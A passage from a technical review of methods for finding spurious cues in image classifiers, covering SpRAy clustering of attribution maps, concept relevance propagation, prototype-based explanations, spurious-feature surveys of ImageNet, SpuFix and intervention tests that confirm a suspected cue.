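Suppose a class has four images. Maps 1 and 2 highlight the horse, and maps 3 and 4 highlight the tag. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, and a map's similarity to itself does not count:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0.1&0.1\\1&0&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0&1\\0.1&0.1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row sums to 1.2. The table lists four eigenvectors. For each one, it gives the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers for a map whose own number is 1. The eigenvalue is 1 minus that average.

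| Numbers for maps 1 to 4 | Neighbours' average | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | (1 − 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 / 1.2 = −0.83 | 1.83 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1 / 1.2 = −0.83 | 1.83 |

The largest gap between eigenvalues comes after the second, which suggests two strategies. The first two eigenvectors place maps 1 and 2 at (1, 1) and maps 3 and 4 at (1, −1), so any clustering algorithm will separate the pairs.

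If maps from different pairs have similarity $c$, the second eigenvalue is $4c/(1+2c)$ and the third is $(2+2c)/(1+2c)$. The gap after the second eigenvalue is the largest only when $c < 1/3$. At $c=0.5$ the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the largest gap comes after the first. An auditor who goes by the largest gap will conclude that there is one strategy, although the two tag maps are twice as similar to each other as to the horse maps.

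### Horses and aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector model and the deep network on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps had gaps after the third and fourth. One of the four clusters had relevance on the horse and rider, and another had it on hurdles and other parts of the show-jumping setting. The other two clusters both had relevance on the copyright tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format ones, so the number of clusters need not equal the number of cues. The tag probably forms two clusters because squeezing both formats into the same square grid changes its shape and position.

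The largest gap for the deep network's horse maps came after the first eigenvalue, so the maps formed one group. The photographs themselves also formed one group, arranged loosely by colour and composition. SpRAy clusters the maps instead of the images because the tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs similar, but receives a large share of the Fisher vector model's relevance.

SpRAy groups attribution maps without human interaction, but people had to look at the clusters to name the four strategies. Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that it summarises a model's strategies without any human interaction is therefore true only of the grouping. People also already knew about the tag from earlier work, so the aeroplane class, whose cue nobody had suspected, is a better test.

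To decide which classes to examine, they compared the smallest eigenvalues of all 20 classes. A low second eigenvalue means some group of maps is almost disconnected from the rest. For the Fisher vector model, "horse" ranked first, followed by "boat", whose clusters reflected the model's reliance on water. For the deep network, "aeroplane" stood out for the unusually large gaps among its smallest eigenvalues. One small "aeroplane" cluster had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

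Those edges came from image preprocessing. The deep network accepts only square inputs, so the software scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight gains smooth blue bands above and below. These bands are not in the original photographs, so even a careful search through the dataset would not have found them. People inspecting the maps by hand had also missed them.

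Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the padding. On aeroplane images, every alternative to repeating the border pixels lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most and a uniform sky blue least, with random uniform colours and cropping in between. On images of other things, padding with a suitable uniform colour raised the score, while noise, cropping and mirrored image content lowered it. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape-format pictures, with padding above and below, than for the roughly 900 portrait-format ones, with padding at the sides. This is consistent with a cue learned from pictures of the sky. The aeroplane still received most of the relevance, so the padding was only a supporting cue.

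The eigenvalues alone did not reveal every unusual strategy. To recognise aeroplanes, the Fisher vector model relied on plain background in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left quarter. This was easy to see in the t-SNE plot but did not stand out in the eigenvalues.

The two models' average precision differed most on classes such as birds, dogs and sheep. It was fairly similar on horses, boats and aeroplanes, so comparing scores would not have led an auditor to any of those three classes. Splitting the test images by a suspected feature can also wrongly suggest that a model uses that feature. Both models found a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but the deep network's maps showed no relevance on the hurdles. The network was responding to the horse, which has a tall, narrow outline when it jumps towards the camera, and to the rider's knees.

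### Why unusual activations are not enough

SpRAy needs a backward pass for every image, whereas the forward pass already produces activations. It would be cheaper to look for images with unusual activations, and spectral signatures, a method for detecting backdoors, does exactly that. For all images with the same label, it takes the activations $a(x_i)$ at one layer, subtracts their mean $\bar a$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

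$$o_i=\big((a(x_i)-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Anders and colleagues, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested this on two versions of CIFAR-10 altered with the same grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In one, they created a Clever Hans cue by adding the patch to 25% of the airplane images. In the other, they created a backdoor by adding it to 10% of all images and changing the labels of those images to "airplane". They trained a small network on each version and measured how well the outlier scores identified the images with the patch. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, for the Clever Hans cue.

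Most images with the backdoor patch show other objects, such as frogs and trucks, so the direction of greatest variation separates them from the real aeroplanes. Real aeroplane images differ far more in background, angle and colour than in whether they have a small patch, so the Clever Hans patch has little influence on $v$.

The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 5,000, the same as the number of real aeroplanes, so about half of the images labelled "airplane" had the backdoor patch, compared with a quarter in the other version. Both networks were weak, with validation accuracies of 46.6% and 49.1%, and Anders and colleagues do not report testing whether the second had learned to use the patch. They also did not run SpRAy on these images, so the experiment shows only that the method requiring less computation failed. Their explanation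 is still convincing. Activations reflect everything a layer responds to, whether or not it affects the class, while relevance gives little weight to variation that does not contribute to the logit.

### A score for ranking many classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is feasible for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore computed a separability score $\tau$ for each class. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them. Let $\varphi_i$ be the position of map $i$ in the spectral embedding, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $C_k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all maps. The spread within clusters and the spread between them are

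$$S_w=\sum_k\sum_{i\in C_k}(\varphi_i-\mu_k)(\varphi_i-\mu_k)^\top,\qquad S_b=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top.$$

The analysis looks for directions $u$ in which $u^\top S_b u$ is as large as possible relative to $u^\top S_w u$. The ratio it reaches is the separability $R(C)$ of the clustering $C$. Averaging over a set $\mathbb K$ of clusterings, for example with different numbers of clusters, gives

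$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb K|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb K}R(C).$$

Suppose, in one dimension, that one cluster has maps at −0.1 and 0.1 and another has maps at 0.9 and 1.1. The between-cluster spread is $0.25+0.25=0.5$ and the within-cluster spread is $4\times0.01=0.04$, so the ratio is 12.5. If the maps lie 0.4 from their cluster means instead of 0.1, the ratio drops to 0.78. Since $S_b$ counts each cluster once regardless of size, a small group of tagged images far enough from the rest can give a class a high score.

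The first test of $\tau$ used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, Anders and colleagues gave 20% of its images a distinctive colour, left all other images white, and trained a small convolutional network. They then coloured every validation image, so a network that relied on the colour would tend to predict the digit that had been coloured in training. For SpRAy they used four neighbours and two clusters, and they kept the relevance of each colour channel separate because summing relevance across the channels would have removed the colour signal they were looking for.

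All ten networks scored 98% to 99% on ordinary images. When the cue had been planted in 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%, $\tau$ was high, and SpRAy found the cue. With 2 and 4, the network had barely learned the colour, and $\tau$ was low. With 8, the network mistook many coloured digits for an 8, so it had learned the cue, but $\tau$ was close to zero and SpRAy did not detect it. With 1, the clusters were clearly separate although the colour misled the network comparatively little, possibly because a map depends on the image as well as the model. A coloured digit has different values in the three colour channels, so its map may differ from a white digit's even if the network makes little use of the colour.

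The second test used VGG-16 and ImageNet. Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by $\tau$ and manually checked the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 random ones for suspected cues. Within the top 20, classes with a suspected cue tended to have higher scores, which gave a high AUC. In the random and bottom sets, $\tau$ distinguished classes with a suspected cue from those without at close to chance level, and even some classes at the very bottom contained a suspected cue.

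Anders and colleagues conclude that a large $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour and that a small one does not rule it out. The test supports the second conclusion better than the first. Each AUC measures only how well $\tau$ orders the classes within one set, and 20 classes allow few comparisons. The random set is the fairer test of the ranking because it covers the whole range of scores. There $\tau$ did hardly better than chance, although cues were so rare that this estimate is also uncertain. The ground truth was the researchers' own reading of the images and class descriptions. An auditor with 1,000 classes can reasonably use $\tau$ to decide which to inspect first, but a low $\tau$ does not justify skipping a class.

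Inspecting the clusters revealed unexpected cues. Pictures of garbage trucks shared a watermark, and pictures of stoles often showed them on mannequins, whose heads received high relevance. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also appeared in other classes. "Laptop" had a very high score because a large cluster contained near-copies of one picture, a computer-drawn laptop seen from behind, with different patterns on its lid.

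A cluster can also leave the cue unclear. One group of stole pictures had rounded corners, but they also all showed the same person in the same blue stole. The model may have relied on the corners, the person or that particular stole.

### Clustering relevance in hidden layers

Maps at the input are similar when their relevance lies in the same place. Clustering them therefore suits a watermark in a fixed corner but not a mannequin head, which can appear almost anywhere. LRP also assigns relevance to neurons in the hidden layers, and the deeper layers respond to an object similarly wherever it appears. Anders and colleagues therefore ran SpRAy on these scores too. They compared $\tau$ at the input and at several layers of VGG-16, using between 2 and 32 clusters, and measured each cluster's contribution by leaving it out and recomputing $\tau$.

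For "laptop" and "mountain bike", $\tau$ was highest at the input. The images in the cluster that contributed most to $\tau$ for "mountain bike" had a grey border and a watermark in fixed positions. For "swimming trunks", $\tau$ peaked at the network's fourth layer. The two clusters that contributed most there contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks with no visible artefact. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. An auditor who inspected only the most separate of the 32 clusters would have missed this problem.

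*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of map more directly, using a network trained on photographs of skin lesions. The researchers clustered the network's relevance for melanoma, a skin cancer. Some melanoma pictures contained a ruler, and the researchers had added a black circle to others to imitate the view through a microscope. Clustering the input maps separated the pictures with the circle but left those with rulers scattered across the plot. Both cues formed clusters when they used the hidden layer instead, keeping only the highest relevance in each channel and ignoring its position. In chest X-rays, SpRAy also easily detected an artificial increase in brightness, which has no location and is hard to recognise in a single map.

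An auditor cannot view hidden-layer relevance as a picture, so they have to guess a cluster's common feature from its images, perhaps with the help of the images' input maps. Discarding position may also blur a cue defined by its position, such as the aeroplane padding.

A separate cluster does not necessarily indicate a fault. Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual reasoning can be valid but rarely needed, and they leave medical experts to decide which it is. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a network playing the video game Breakout, the clusters matched phases of the game before and after the network opened a tunnel through the wall of bricks.

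### Settings and the errors they cause

SpRAy has many settings, and a poor choice usually hides a cue without any sign that something went wrong.

| Setting | Poor choice | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Too few | Many eigenvalues near zero and many tiny clusters, often of near-identical pictures |
| Neighbours | Too many | One large group, with the affected images linked to clean ones |
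| Clusters | Too few | A cluster in which only some images share the cue |
| Clusters | Too many | Several clusters with the same cue |
| Layer | Too early | Images with a movable cue scattered across the plot |
| Layer | Too late | No cluster for a cue tied to fixed pixels |
| Size of the grid | Too coarse | A small tag merged with its surroundings |

The number of neighbours matters most for rare cues. Suppose 3 of 300 horse images have a tag and each map links to its six nearest neighbours. There are only two other tagged maps, so at least four of a tagged map's six links go to untagged maps. If all links count equally, at least two thirds of its link weight leaves the group, and the group will hardly show in the eigenvalues. If links have a weight of 1 inside the group and 0.1 outside, as in the four-map example, the share of weight leaving the group falls to one sixth. Lapuschkin and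 colleagues found little difference between equal and distance-based links in PASCAL VOC, but a fifth of the horse images in that dataset had the tag.

A cue can also be too common for SpRAy to isolate. If every horse image had the tag, all the maps would highlight it and form a single group. SpRAy therefore needs some images of the class without the cue, but nobody has to identify them beforehand, and the cue need not appear in any other class. For very common cues, Pahde and colleagues suggest a related method, prototypical concept-based explanations. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the hidden-layer relevance and presents the centre of each as a typical strategy, so the auditor also examines what the model usually does.

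Input maps must be aligned before they can be meaningfully compared. Brain scans allow this, and *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes warping the maps to a standard brain template before clustering, so that each cell covers the same anatomy in every patient. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) lists similar steps without the warping. Photographs of horses have no such template, which is another reason to try the hidden layers.

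Software can do part of this work. Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, the manual for one implementation, recommends starting with cosine similarity and an automatic choice of the number of clusters, and advises against using the method with very few images or with noisy, poorly aligned maps. The program also assigns a risk level by rule of thumb, and the manual suggests investigating small clusters with very localised relevance. That rule suits watermarks, but it could easily miss a classifier's reliance on the water around boats or on upper bodies in "swimming trunks". ViRelAy, an interactive viewer for such analyses, shows the plot, the clusters, the images and their maps together, and leaves more of the judgement to the auditor.

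Trying several settings is less risky here than with a single map, because a cluster is only a lead for an experiment to confirm. The auditor should first examine groups that persist across grid sizes and neighbour counts, and should look at more than the most clearly separated one. Once the auditor accepts a cluster as a suspected cue, its membership also labels every image as having the cue or not, which repairs such as ClArC require. Delzer and Bender found that these labels become unreliable when the features are complex or some groups are very small.

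## Attributing decisions to internal features when cues overlap in the image

When a photographer's name runs across a horse's flank, the lettering and the coat occupy the same pixels. An attribution map gives each of those pixels a single score that adds up all the ways the network used it, which can hide conflicts between them. In the small network with one input for a tag and one for a horse, the tag's score of 2 was the sum of 4 from the first hidden unit, as evidence for "horse", and −2 from the second, as evidence against it.

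Attributing a decision to hidden units can separate cues that overlap in the image, which attributing it to pixels can't, provided that different units respond to different cues. In a convolutional network, researchers usually analyse channels. One channel might respond to fur and another to white lettering. Researchers call the pattern a channel responds to a concept if a person can recognise and name it.

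### Restricting the backward pass to chosen channels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, add a mask to LRP. The auditor picks one or more channels in a hidden layer, and only relevance that passes through them continues down to the pixels:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,m_j R_j,$$

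where $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Layers without a mask work as in ordinary LRP. In the small network, keeping only the first hidden unit gives the tag 4 points and the horse 2. Keeping only the second gives them −2 and 3, and the two maps add up to the ordinary one.

A channel's relevance for a prediction is the sum of the relevance at all its positions, so one backward pass is enough to rank all the channels in a layer. The auditor can also compute a separate relevance map for each channel and add up the relevance inside one region, such as the horse's flank, to rank the channels by how much that region contributed to the prediction through each of them.

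For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary attribution map highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. The channel ranking put a dotted texture on the bird's body first. A texture spread over many pixels can contribute more in total than a small bright spot on the map, but this is easy to miss by eye.

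### Finding out what a channel responds to

Auditors commonly name a channel by looking at the images on which it is most active. Achtibat and colleagues instead use the images on which it has the most relevance for a chosen class, a method they call relevance maximisation. The method selects existing images, although Delzer and Bender describe it as synthesising inputs. The channel's relevance map then shows which part of each image to look at.

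Activity and relevance can differ because relevance also depends on what the later layers do with a channel. In one network, several channels responded to rows of buttons. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for computer keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. Someone who grouped the channels by activation would have mistaken them for duplicates.

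Achtibat and colleagues used both tools on an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They ranked the channels of a VGG-16 network by their relevance within the watermark. The images that most activated the top channels suggested that these channels detected white strokes, but the images in which the channels were most relevant showed that the network used them mainly for written characters. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, they found that the channels supported the prediction but did not determine it.

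They then started from one of these channels and looked for every class that used it. They found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". But the network also used the channel for the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, which are valid evidence. Switching the channel off for every class could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the classes affected by watermarks.

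A user study also tested whether people benefit from the extra detail. It used two fine-tuned networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. For each explanation method, 25 people judged whether the border had affected a prediction. With channel maps and example images, participants recognised an influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled one out in 73%. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants who saw integrated gradients were nevertheless the most confident, and those who saw channel maps found their explanations the least clear. Everyone knew about the border beforehand, so the study supports using channel maps and example images to check a suspected cue but doesn't show whether they help people discover one.

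### Typical strategies and unusual predictions

A ranking of channels does not show whether that ranking is normal for the class. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), the method that Pahde and colleagues recommend for very common cues, make this comparison. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compute a vector $\nu$ of channel relevances for every training image of a class $k$ and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors:

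$$p_k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

Each mean $\mu_i$ is a prototype, a typical combination of channel relevances, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to one. A new prediction gets the score $\log p_k(\nu)$, and a low score means it is unusual. The difference $\nu-\mu_i$ from the nearest prototype shows which channels contributed more or less than usual.

Suppose the only prototype for "flamingo" has a relevance of 6 for red plumage and 2 for water, and the two relevances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A prediction with relevances of 3 for plumage and 5 for water is three standard deviations off on each. Its score is $\tfrac12(3^2+3^2)=9$ below the prototype's, and the differences of −3 for plumage and +3 for water show that the network relied on the water more than usual.

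Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the score separates a class of animals from closely related classes. Across three networks, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.83 when they fitted the mixture to LRP relevances and 0.54 to 0.61 when they fitted it to activations. This is good evidence for using relevance, but it is less informative about Clever Hans behaviour because the images to detect came from other classes.

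Flagged predictions are unusual relative to the training data, so predictions that rely on a cue common in that data may not be flagged. The most characteristic concept of the prototype for "carton" was the Chinese watermark that SpRAy had also revealed, so a picture with that watermark counts as ordinary. The outliers included a group of cartons with cats inside, where the network had used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". With more prototypes, this group got its own prototype, and the same predictions became typical. A blurry picture from an unrelated dataset also counted as a typical "Windsor tie", apparently because many training images of that class have a low resolution.

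Somebody therefore has to inspect every prototype before treating a high score as support for a prediction. The method also needs many images. For 512 channels, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ has 131,328 distinct entries, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images to estimate them from. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

### Crowd workers judge single neurons

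Two surveys examined internal features across much of ImageNet, both using the penultimate layer of adversarially robust networks. In this layer, the last before the logits, a neuron's contribution to a class is its activation times a weight. Adversarially robust networks have learned to resist small pixel changes meant to fool them. Altering an image to increase a neuron's activation tends to produce something recognizable in such a network, but mostly produces noise in an ordinary one.

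In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) selected 232 classes and, for each, the five neurons with the largest average contribution. For each neuron, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and versions that exaggerated the feature, and judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority of workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious, and these affected 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

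To extend these judgements, Singla and Feizi took, for each neuron, the 65 images of the class that activated it most. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, workers found that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing on the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, with masks that mark the spurious regions and the object regions.

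They then added noise to the marked regions and measured how much accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 convolutional network lost. It normally classified "drake" with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered that by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. This criterion is lenient because a single such pair is enough. The test also does not show whether water without a drake would produce the same prediction.

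### Harmful components in ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, address that question by calling a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when the object is absent. They also look for combinations of neurons. Let $\phi(x)$ be the penultimate activations and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them neuron by neuron gives the contributions $\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x)$. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions $v_l$ along which these contributions vary most among the class's training images. The part of the logit that belongs to direction $l$ is

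$$\alpha_l(x)=s_l\,v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x)-m_k\big),$$

where $m_k$ is the average of $\psi_k$ over the class's training images and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Adding up all the $\alpha_l$ and a constant gives the logit exactly.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance and altered a plain grey image to maximise each $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. One person labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the results, leaving 322 harmful components in 233 classes. The second component for "hummingbird" corresponded to a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images. None of the five top-ranked single neurons for that class captured the feeder, because they all responded to similar pictures. Across ImageNet, the single-neuron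 approach found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but used weaker criteria.

A component can also help find the images needed to test it. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked for pictures that showed the suspected cue without the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. Where there were too few, they also searched Flickr. They gathered 75 such images for each of 100 features and called the set Spurious ImageNet. Collecting these disambiguating data required a suspected cue and a large pool of other pictures, but no labels for the cue in the training set.

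The score on this set is the mean AUC over the 100 features. For the feeder feature, the AUC measures how well the predicted probability of "hummingbird" separates the feeder pictures from pictures of real hummingbirds. A model that ignores the cues should score close to 1. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified, so the scores exaggerate how often a feeder causes a model to misclassify a picture in practice.

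### Suppressing a component without retraining

Once a person has marked the harmful components $S_k$ of a class, SpuFix, the repair in the same paper, subtracts their positive parts from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max(\alpha_l(x),0).$$

This needs no new labels. To transfer the repair to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its penultimate layer that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images, and truncate it instead.

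| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The large gain in the first row is partly due to the choice of test pictures, which Neuhaus and colleagues selected for their high $\alpha_l$ in that same network. The other gains are small but consistent. Training on the larger ImageNet-21k helps more than the repair does. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, are separate classes in that dataset, so training pushes a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds.

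SpuFix works best on cues that are rare within their class, because it measures $\alpha_l$ from the class average, which already includes some of the cue's effect. If a feeder adds 2 points to the logit and appears in 30% of the training images in the class, the average contains 0.6 points, so SpuFix removes 1.4 and leaves 0.6. If a watermark with the same effect appeared in 90% of the images, SpuFix would leave 1.8 of the 2 points.

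### Searching for units by text

Even with good example images, someone has to look at hundreds of units. SemanticLens, a method from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, lets an auditor search them by typing a word. It uses a foundation model, a large pretrained model that serves many purposes. In this case the model is a version of CLIP, which gives a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. For each neuron, the method takes the most activating images, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP vectors into one vector $\vartheta$. The match with a text vector $t$ is

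$$\cos(t,\vartheta)-\cos(t_0,\vartheta),$$

where $t_0$ is the vector of an empty caption. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to text laid over images.

To audit a class fully, one lists valid and spurious concepts and compares every relevant neuron with both lists. A person then inspects the neurons that match neither. For "ox", the network relied on horns and rough fur, but also on carts, palm trees and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training images. Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 other classes and found relevant spurious or background features in all of them, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

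When artificially generated pictures contained no ox and only one of the ox cues (a person, a palm tree or a cart), the "ox" logit separated them almost perfectly from pictures of real oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. An auditor who tested one cue at a time would probably have called each of them harmless. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions in more than half of the pictures.

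The search depends on what the foundation model can represent. A general CLIP model may have no useful vector for the cell layers of an ovarian follicle, and Dreyer and colleagues used a version trained on skin lesions for their medical tests. DiDAE, the method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), applies a related idea to the foundation model itself. It splits the model's embeddings into separate semantic components and uses them to produce altered versions of an image, without needing a classifier to explain.

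### When one channel does not stand for one concept

Apart from the component analysis of Neuhaus and colleagues, these audits treat each channel or neuron as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues call this a simplification, and there is good evidence that it often fails. In *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), one neuron of a ResNet-50 responded to both lipstick and wild boar. SemanticLens measures such mixing by splitting a neuron's example images into two clusters and subtracting the cosine similarity of the clusters' CLIP vectors from 1. Vision transformers usually had less interpretable units than larger convolutional networks, so naming single units is riskier in transformers.

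PURE separates the concepts by which neurons in the layer below activate the neuron. It computes how much each lower neuron contributed for each of the 100 most activating images, then clusters the images by these contributions. Lipstick and boar form different clusters because they excite different lower neurons. This gave cleaner groups than clustering activations, as measured with CLIP. But PURE only sorts images. The network still has one neuron for both concepts, so switching it off affects both.

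Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into actual units. They divide a neuron's incoming weights $W$ among several subunits so that

$$\sum_c w^{(c)}=W,$$

and divide the bias in a similar way. The subunits therefore always add up to the original neuron, and the network's output stays the same. They tested the method on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. A score for how alike each unit's top images are rose from 36 to 65, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features and reproduce the activations only approximately, scored between 19 and 57. The score relies on the model's own representation, but a ranking by three vision-language models also placed DUNE second of twelve.

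The top images for a mixed unit may show only the stronger concept, so an audit can miss a watermark in a channel that looks like a fur detector. Zeroing a mixed channel removes valid evidence along with the cue. Relevance maximisation helps when the two concepts support different classes, as with the watermarks and the puma's whiskers, but less when both support the same class.

A cue can also spread over many units. Splitting the units doesn't solve this because, as Bağcı and colleagues note, subunits of different neurons may encode the same concept. In the SemanticLens tests on a skin-cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues identified 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer as detectors of rulers, plasters, reddened skin and other spurious cues, and removed them. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but the network remained almost as sensitive to the artefacts as before. A red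 tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%, presumably because the remaining neurons also carried some of the cue. To capture such a cue, an auditor needs a direction that combines many neurons, such as a CAV, and finding one requires a set of images sorted by whether they contain the cue.

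## Confirming that a suspected cue changes the decision

A cluster of similar maps, or a channel that responds to lettering, points to a cue the classifier may be using. To confirm that it uses the cue, the auditor has to change the cue, keep everything else the same, and check whether the prediction changes. The auditor can make the change in the image or in the activations of a hidden layer. Image edits are easier to interpret and don't require access to the network's internals.

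### Editing the image

Erasing a cue shows whether the model's prediction requires it, while pasting the cue into another image, as with the horse tag, shows whether it can shift the prediction towards the class. Suppose a model predicts "horse" if it detects either a tag or the outline of a horse. Erasing the tag from a clear photograph of a horse will change little, but the model will still call a tagged car a horse. An auditor who only erases cues may therefore miss the fault.

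Every edit also does some damage beyond removing the cue. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that blacking out pixels can bias the test, because the network may respond to the black regions themselves. For example, a network trained on ImageNet might mistake several black rectangles for a crossword puzzle, which is one of its classes. With transformers, the auditor can avoid this by leaving the affected patches out of the input. For other networks, the usual remedy is a control edit that does similar damage but leaves the cue intact.

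| Edit | Control |
|---|---|
| Erase the tag | Fill an area of the same size in another corner, and the same corner of untagged images |
| Paste the tag | Paste different lettering of the same size and contrast |
| Remove a colour cast | Shift the colours equally far in another direction |
| Change the padding | Try several fillings, on images of other classes too |

Suppose erasing the tag lowers the "horse" logit by 3 on average, and filling an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.8. The tag itself then accounts for about 2.2 points of the drop. Logits are better for this comparison than probabilities, which barely change when the model is confident. With two classes, if the difference between their logits falls from 7 to 5, the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

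A further control is to make the same edit to the test images of a network trained without the cue. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and trained several networks on it. Adding a timestamp to every test image lowered the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet-18, from 84% to 54%. They also brightened 20% of the images of one class in a hand X-ray dataset, and brightening every test image lowered accuracy from 76% to 48%. A small timestamp is unlikely to lower accuracy that much unless the network has learned to use it. But brightening alters every pixel, so some of the second drop might also occur in a network trained on unaltered X-rays.

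To test real artefacts, Pahde and colleagues cut plasters, rulers and skin markings out of some images and pasted them onto others. They located the artefacts automatically and warn that the resulting masks contain errors. A poor mask can include some of the original skin around a plaster, and then the test no longer isolates the effect of the plaster.

### Cues that nobody can edit

A person's job or income can't be pasted into a brain scan, so Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, resampled the test data to check a network that estimates age from such scans. For each suspected cue, they drew two groups of participants with the same distribution of ages. They kept the cue's natural correlation with age in one group and removed it in the other by balancing the cue within each two-year age band. If the network used the cue as a stand-in for age, its error should be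 larger in the balanced group.

For the six cues they could test by resampling, the mean error changed by no more than 0.07 years, against an overall error of 2.9 years. They could not test two other cues. For example, they could not balance employment status within the youngest age bands, which contained no retired people. Resampling can only use disambiguating data that already exist in the collection.

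They also ran a conditional independence test to check whether the prediction still varies with a cue after accounting for age and the other suspected cues. It detected small dependencies on three cues, including the scan date, which resampling could not test. This kind of test is more sensitive, but a statistically clear dependence can be too small to matter for the decision.

### From example images to a direction

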